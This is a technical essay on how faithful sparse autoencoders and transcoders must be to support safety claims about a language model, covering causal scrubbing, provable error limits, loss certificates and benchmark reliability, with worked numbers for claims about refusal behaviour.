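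Even a cut-off of 99 percent would not support an absence claim. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, recovering 99 percent of the compute would let the loss rise by 0.05 percent, or about 0.0014 for a model with a loss of 2.71. Missing a behaviour that affects one token in 100,000 may add only 0.00005 to the loss, so the replacement could miss 27 such behaviours and still meet the cut-off. For a presence claim, the cut-off would be needlessly strict, because researchers can test the mechanism in the original model.

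### Resampling what should not matter

Causal scrubbing, which the safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, is better suited to completeness claims. For example, if a group of activations is supposed to carry only the type of the last open bracket, researchers swap in values from another text with the same type of open bracket. The score is the share of the model's performance that survives all the permitted swaps:

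recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_original)

Here L is the average loss, and the baseline is a model that has lost all the relevant information.

A cut-off on this score also needs a limit on the explanation's size, because the uninformative explanation "everything depends on the whole input" permits no swaps and therefore scores 100 percent.

The score also depends on which inputs supply the swapped values. If a mechanism is active on one input in a million, about two in a million random swaps will involve it, because either the original text or the substitute can activate it. The chance that 100,000 swaps include even one of these is about 18 percent, and a single large failure would barely change the average.

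Researchers can instead search for the most damaging change, but then the threshold must specify how extensive the search should be. In the removal test by Bushnaq and colleagues, the KL divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps to 1.35 after 40, so the same decomposition would pass a limit of 1 at 20 steps but fail it at 40.

### Worst-case limits on the error

A search can always miss a worse case, so some researchers have tried to prove limits instead. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff, in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed such a limit for sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They call an autoencoder δ-equivalent to the original model at some layer, on a set S of activations, if

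‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in S

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest error in any single coordinate. For a transcoder the condition is

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in S

where TC(h) is the transcoder's output. The replacement counts as faithful if δ is "sufficiently small".

This definition improves on the unexplained share by covering every activation in S, however rare. But Ladner and Althoff don't say how small the error must be. Their number also has to be converted to a total length before anyone can use it. If activations have d coordinates, an error of δ in each coordinate has a total length of δ√d. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so δ = 1 allows an error about 28 units long.

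To build the sets, Ladner and Althoff took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and chose a word with many meanings from each. They changed only the text before that word, by replacing one content word with a synonym, replacing every content word with a synonym, or having a language model rephrase the text. They ran every variant through the original model, recorded the activations at the chosen word, and defined S as the smallest box that contains them.

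They then searched each box for the point at which the 20 most active features differed most from those on the original sentence. They tested nine replacement models from five families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The table shows the lowest and highest layer-averaged overlap among the nine models, and the last column gives the approximate number of shared features.

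| Change to the sentence | Overlap | Features still in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.37 to 0.79 | 11 to 18 |
| Synonyms for all earlier content words | 0.18 to 0.62 | 6 to 15 |
| Full rephrasing | 0.13 to 0.54 | 5 to 14 |

In the worst layer of the worst replacement, the overlap was 0.27 for one synonym and 0.05 for a full rephrasing.

Most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence, so these figures don't show what happens when someone changes a word. If S contains one sentence and one paraphrase, and they differ in all 768 coordinates, the box has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and only two of them are real activations. The paper's main example, a request to "culture a sample" using laboratory equipment, has this problem. One permitted change replaces "someone" with "somebody". At the point the search found, only three of the eight most active features remained, and the four about biology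 were gone. This shows that a feature-based monitor could fail near this sentence, but not that writing "somebody" would make it fail.

Ladner and Althoff bounded the smallest δ for each box from both sides. They got a lower limit by searching for the largest error, since the true worst case is at least as bad as anything the search found. They got an upper limit from a verifier, a program that pushes the whole box through the network at once. At each nonlinear step, the verifier encloses all possible outputs in a slightly larger shape that is easier to compute with, so the upper limit is certain to hold but may be too high.

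For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the upper limit was typically below 1. The original model's activations moved by about that much under the same changes to the input, so the upper limit is about as large as the effect of a paraphrase. Both the lower and upper limits grew in later layers, so the growth isn't due only to a weakness of the verifier. The autoencoders for the other models showed the same pattern. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the later layers of GPT-2's replacements are arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

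That conclusion may be too strong, because δ measures error in absolute units and the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models. The boxes also come from each layer's own activations, so they may widen as the activations grow. Dividing δ by each layer's typical activation size would show how much of the trend is a real loss of fidelity.

Ladner and Althoff reduced the upper limit by about 90 percent by retraining GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with an extra penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. The number of active features also fell, from 74 to 14. But the median upper limit was still about 50 units per coordinate, while the box for the median sentence extended only 0.69 units from its centre.

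The benefit also depends heavily on the inputs. In a separate test, they gave every sentence a box of the same size. The median upper limits were:

| Distance from centre to side of box | Standard autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |

For the smallest box, retraining made the limit almost three times worse because the retrained autoencoder was less accurate on ordinary inputs. A rule that δ must be below 50 would accept only the retrained autoencoder at a distance of 0.05, but a rule that δ must be below 20 would accept only the standard one at a distance of 0.01.

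Retraining did little to make the features themselves provably stable. The verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the box for only 2 or 3 of the original top 20. The true number may be higher, because the proof lets every rival feature reach its highest possible value at the same time.

Some change in the active features is also expected. The original model changed its next-token prediction on 21 percent of paraphrases in which one word was replaced by a synonym. If the model processes the two sentences differently, a faithful replacement should have different active features too. Ladner and Althoff therefore think it reasonable to attribute the low overlap after retraining to the original model's fragility. They point out that a replacement whose features never changed would have perfect overlap but be useless.

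But the original model's fragility can't explain everything. The lowest and highest overlaps for one synonym both came from replacements for GPT-2, 0.37 for its autoencoder and 0.79 for its transcoder. The two describe different activity, but the gap suggests that the choice of replacement matters a great deal. Repeating the measurement using only real paraphrases that hardly change the original's predictions would be informative.

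There is also no guarantee for a whole model yet. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from recorded activations instead of following one set of inputs through the network. To join the layers into a single proof, they would have to show that everything that can leave one layer fits inside the next layer's box. But at layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small. They acknowledge that even with such a proof, a faithful replacement might have no feature for something unsafe.

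### Certifying the original through its replacement

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) offers a test with a definite threshold for passing. The test replaces the activations at one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's reconstructions and checks whether the resulting model is good enough to use in proving something about the original.

What they prove is an upper limit on the original's average prediction loss on new text. It has three parts:

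R(original) ≤ R(proxy) + g + Δη

R is the average loss. The proxy is the model with activations reconstructed using only features that appeared in a separate calibration sample. The gap g is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with unrestricted reconstructions. The mismatch rate η is the chance that a new input needs a feature that never appeared in calibration, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Researchers estimate these quantities from N test sequences, so they add a margin for sampling error proportional to 1/√N.

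A model passes if the limit is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call such a limit non-vacuous.

The proof assumes that the test sequences are independent samples from the same source as the text the claim covers. It also requires a bounded loss, so the model's predictions are mixed half and half with uniform guessing. The experiment used 32-token sequences of English web text, allowed 64 active features per token, and used a 95 percent confidence level.

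For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the proxy's loss was 6.21 bits, the gap was 0.92 and the mismatch term was 0.05, for a total of 7.17 bits. With 10,000 test sequences, the sampling margin raised the limit to 7.92 bits, far below the 16.97 bits of uniform guessing. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B also passed, and all three models passed a stricter version that widens the margin to cover every possible set of features of the same size.

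Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B could not pass with any amount of test data, because their three terms already added up to more than 16.97 bits. Under the stricter version, layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 first passed at 450,000, 150,000, 90,000 and 10,000 sequences, respectively. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that reconstructions at later layers were more accurate and that the remaining layers amplified their errors less. The layers of GPT-2 Small differed much less from one another.

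The pass mark is very lenient. If the reconstruction usually makes predictions worse, the proxy's loss is roughly the original's loss plus g, so the limit is roughly R(original) + 2g. Llama's loss was 5.29 bits, which means that g could be as high as

(16.97 − 5.29) / 2 ≈ 5.8 bits

before the layer failed, even with unlimited data. The proxy could have more than twice the original's loss and still pass. At layer 20, which did pass, the original and the model with reconstructed activations had the same most likely next token only 36 percent of the time. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four answers per question, accuracy fell from 63 to 44 percent. Even at layer 30, the two models agreed on only 67 percent of tokens.

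The result also depends on the number of active features. The Llama autoencoders normally use 192, so the limit of 64 may partly explain the failure in the early layers. At layer 30, the stricter version needed about 774,000 sequences with 16 active features, but about 1,000 with 128.

Testing the original model directly on the same 10,000 sequences gave a tighter upper limit on its loss, 5.50 bits. The calculation using the autoencoder is still useful because its three terms show where a replacement fails. It supports the claim that the replacement preserves some of the original's average predictive ability on one kind of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly exclude claims about what the features mean or cause. The certificates still held when they replaced 15 percent of the tokens at random, but not on completely random text.

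### Benchmarks for the features themselves

If low error can come with bad features, one could set a threshold on feature quality instead. SAEBench is the standard set of tests for feature quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench measures by repeating each test with different random seeds, following autoencoders through training, and, where possible, using artificial data with known features.

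Two of the measures did badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male. Researchers remove the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation starts with a classifier for each of several professions. Researchers remove the features that matter most to one classifier and check whether its accuracy drops more than that of the others.

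When researchers removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell as training went on, as if the autoencoders were getting worse. On the artificial data, the bias-removal score was negatively correlated with true quality when many features were removed. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either score to evaluate autoencoders.

Random variation alone can determine whether an autoencoder reaches a pass mark. When the targeted test removed 50 features, the same autoencoder scored 0.094 on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.021. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the pass mark is 0.10, a single run would pass about 39 percent of the time. A developer who ran the test three times and reported the best score would pass about 77 percent of the time.

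The most reliable feature measure uses simple classifiers trained on a few features at a time, with 113 datasets instead of the 5 in the original version. It separated very different autoencoders well but did poorly on variants of the same design. Across four such variants, Chanin could confidently distinguish differences from chance on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The scores' rankings of the variants were also nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08.

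Reconstruction error was the most stable and precise measure, but it can be lower for worse features, which makes it awkward to use for a threshold.

No developer's safety framework or technical standard appears to set a minimum fidelity for replacement models. Neither Ladner and Althoff nor Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal cite an external requirement that their limits are meant to meet. A general requirement would probably be premature, because whoever set it would have to choose one claim and one set of inputs for all developers. A standard could more usefully require developers to state their safety claim and derive the limit from it.

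### Working backwards from three claims

Consider again a model whose activations have 1,000 coordinates and a variance of 10,000. A developer wants to make three claims about how it refuses dangerous requests:

- A "danger" feature raises a "refuse" feature by at least 2 units on average.
- At least half of the influence on the refusal goes back to the user's request, along paths with ten steps.
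- Nothing missing from the replacement model changes the refusal score by more than 1 unit.

The developer can test the link between the two features in the original model. Suppose that suppressing the "danger" feature lowers the "refuse" feature by 4 units on average, with a standard deviation of 4 across prompts. For 95 percent confidence that the true average is at least 2, the number of prompts n has to satisfy

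1.645 × 4/√n ≤ 4 − 2

which gives n ≥ 11. The quantity to limit is the sampling error of the measured effect, and the unexplained share doesn't appear in the calculation.

For the ten-step claim, the developer has to limit the influence that enters from error nodes. Suppose the request accounts for 80 percent of the influence that researchers can trace to the start of the graph. If a share q of each node's input comes from features or tokens, the claim requires

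0.8 q¹⁰ ≥ 0.5

so q has to be at least 95.4 percent, and error nodes may supply at most 4.6 percent of the input at each step. The average completeness of about 0.95 in *CLT-Forge*, among the highest reported, would just miss this, since 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ is 0.48.

This assumes that the visible steps are correct. If the developer also wants to predict to within 50 percent how changing the request affects the refusal, and every step could be too strong by the same proportion r, then (1 + r)¹⁰ must be at most 1.5. Each step can therefore be too strong by at most about 4.1 percent. Ameisen and colleagues found a normalized squared error of about 0.4 one layer after an intervention, which corresponds to an error vector about 63 percent as long as the real effect. These limits don't apply to the weaker claim that the request influences the refusal, which the developer can test in the original model.

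The claim that nothing missing matters requires a limit on the error for every input it covers. Suppose the developer can show that changing an activation by 1 unit never changes the refusal score by more than 0.2. An error of length ‖e‖ then changes the score by at most 0.2‖e‖, so the claim requires

0.2 ‖e‖ ≤ 1

or an error of at most 5 units on every input. That is 0.25 percent of the variance. In terms of δ, the limit is 5/√1000, or about 0.16 per coordinate. If errors at ten layers could add up, and each layer gets an equal part of the allowance, the limit per layer falls to 0.5 units, which is 0.0025 percent of the variance or a δ of about 0.016.

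| Claim | What the developer must limit | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| One link adds at least 2 units | Standard error of the effect in the original model | 1.2 units, or 11 prompts |
| Half the influence comes from the request | Share of each node's input from error nodes | 4.6 percent |
| Nothing missing changes the score by over 1 unit | Error on every input, at one layer | 5 units |
| The same, with errors at ten layers | Error on every input, at each layer | 0.5 units |

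The figure of 0.2 is itself hard to establish. It has to hold for every input and every change up to the size of the error, so measuring the gradient on a few prompts is not enough.

The same calculation can start from a known error and give the strongest claim that error supports. With an unexplained share of 11.5 percent, as in Anthropic's 18-layer model, the typical error in this hypothetical model would be about 34 units. Even if no input had a larger error, the most the developer could claim from a single layer is that nothing missing from the reconstruction changes the refusal score by more than 6.8 units. If refusing normally scores 4 units higher than complying, a missing mechanism could still reverse the decision.
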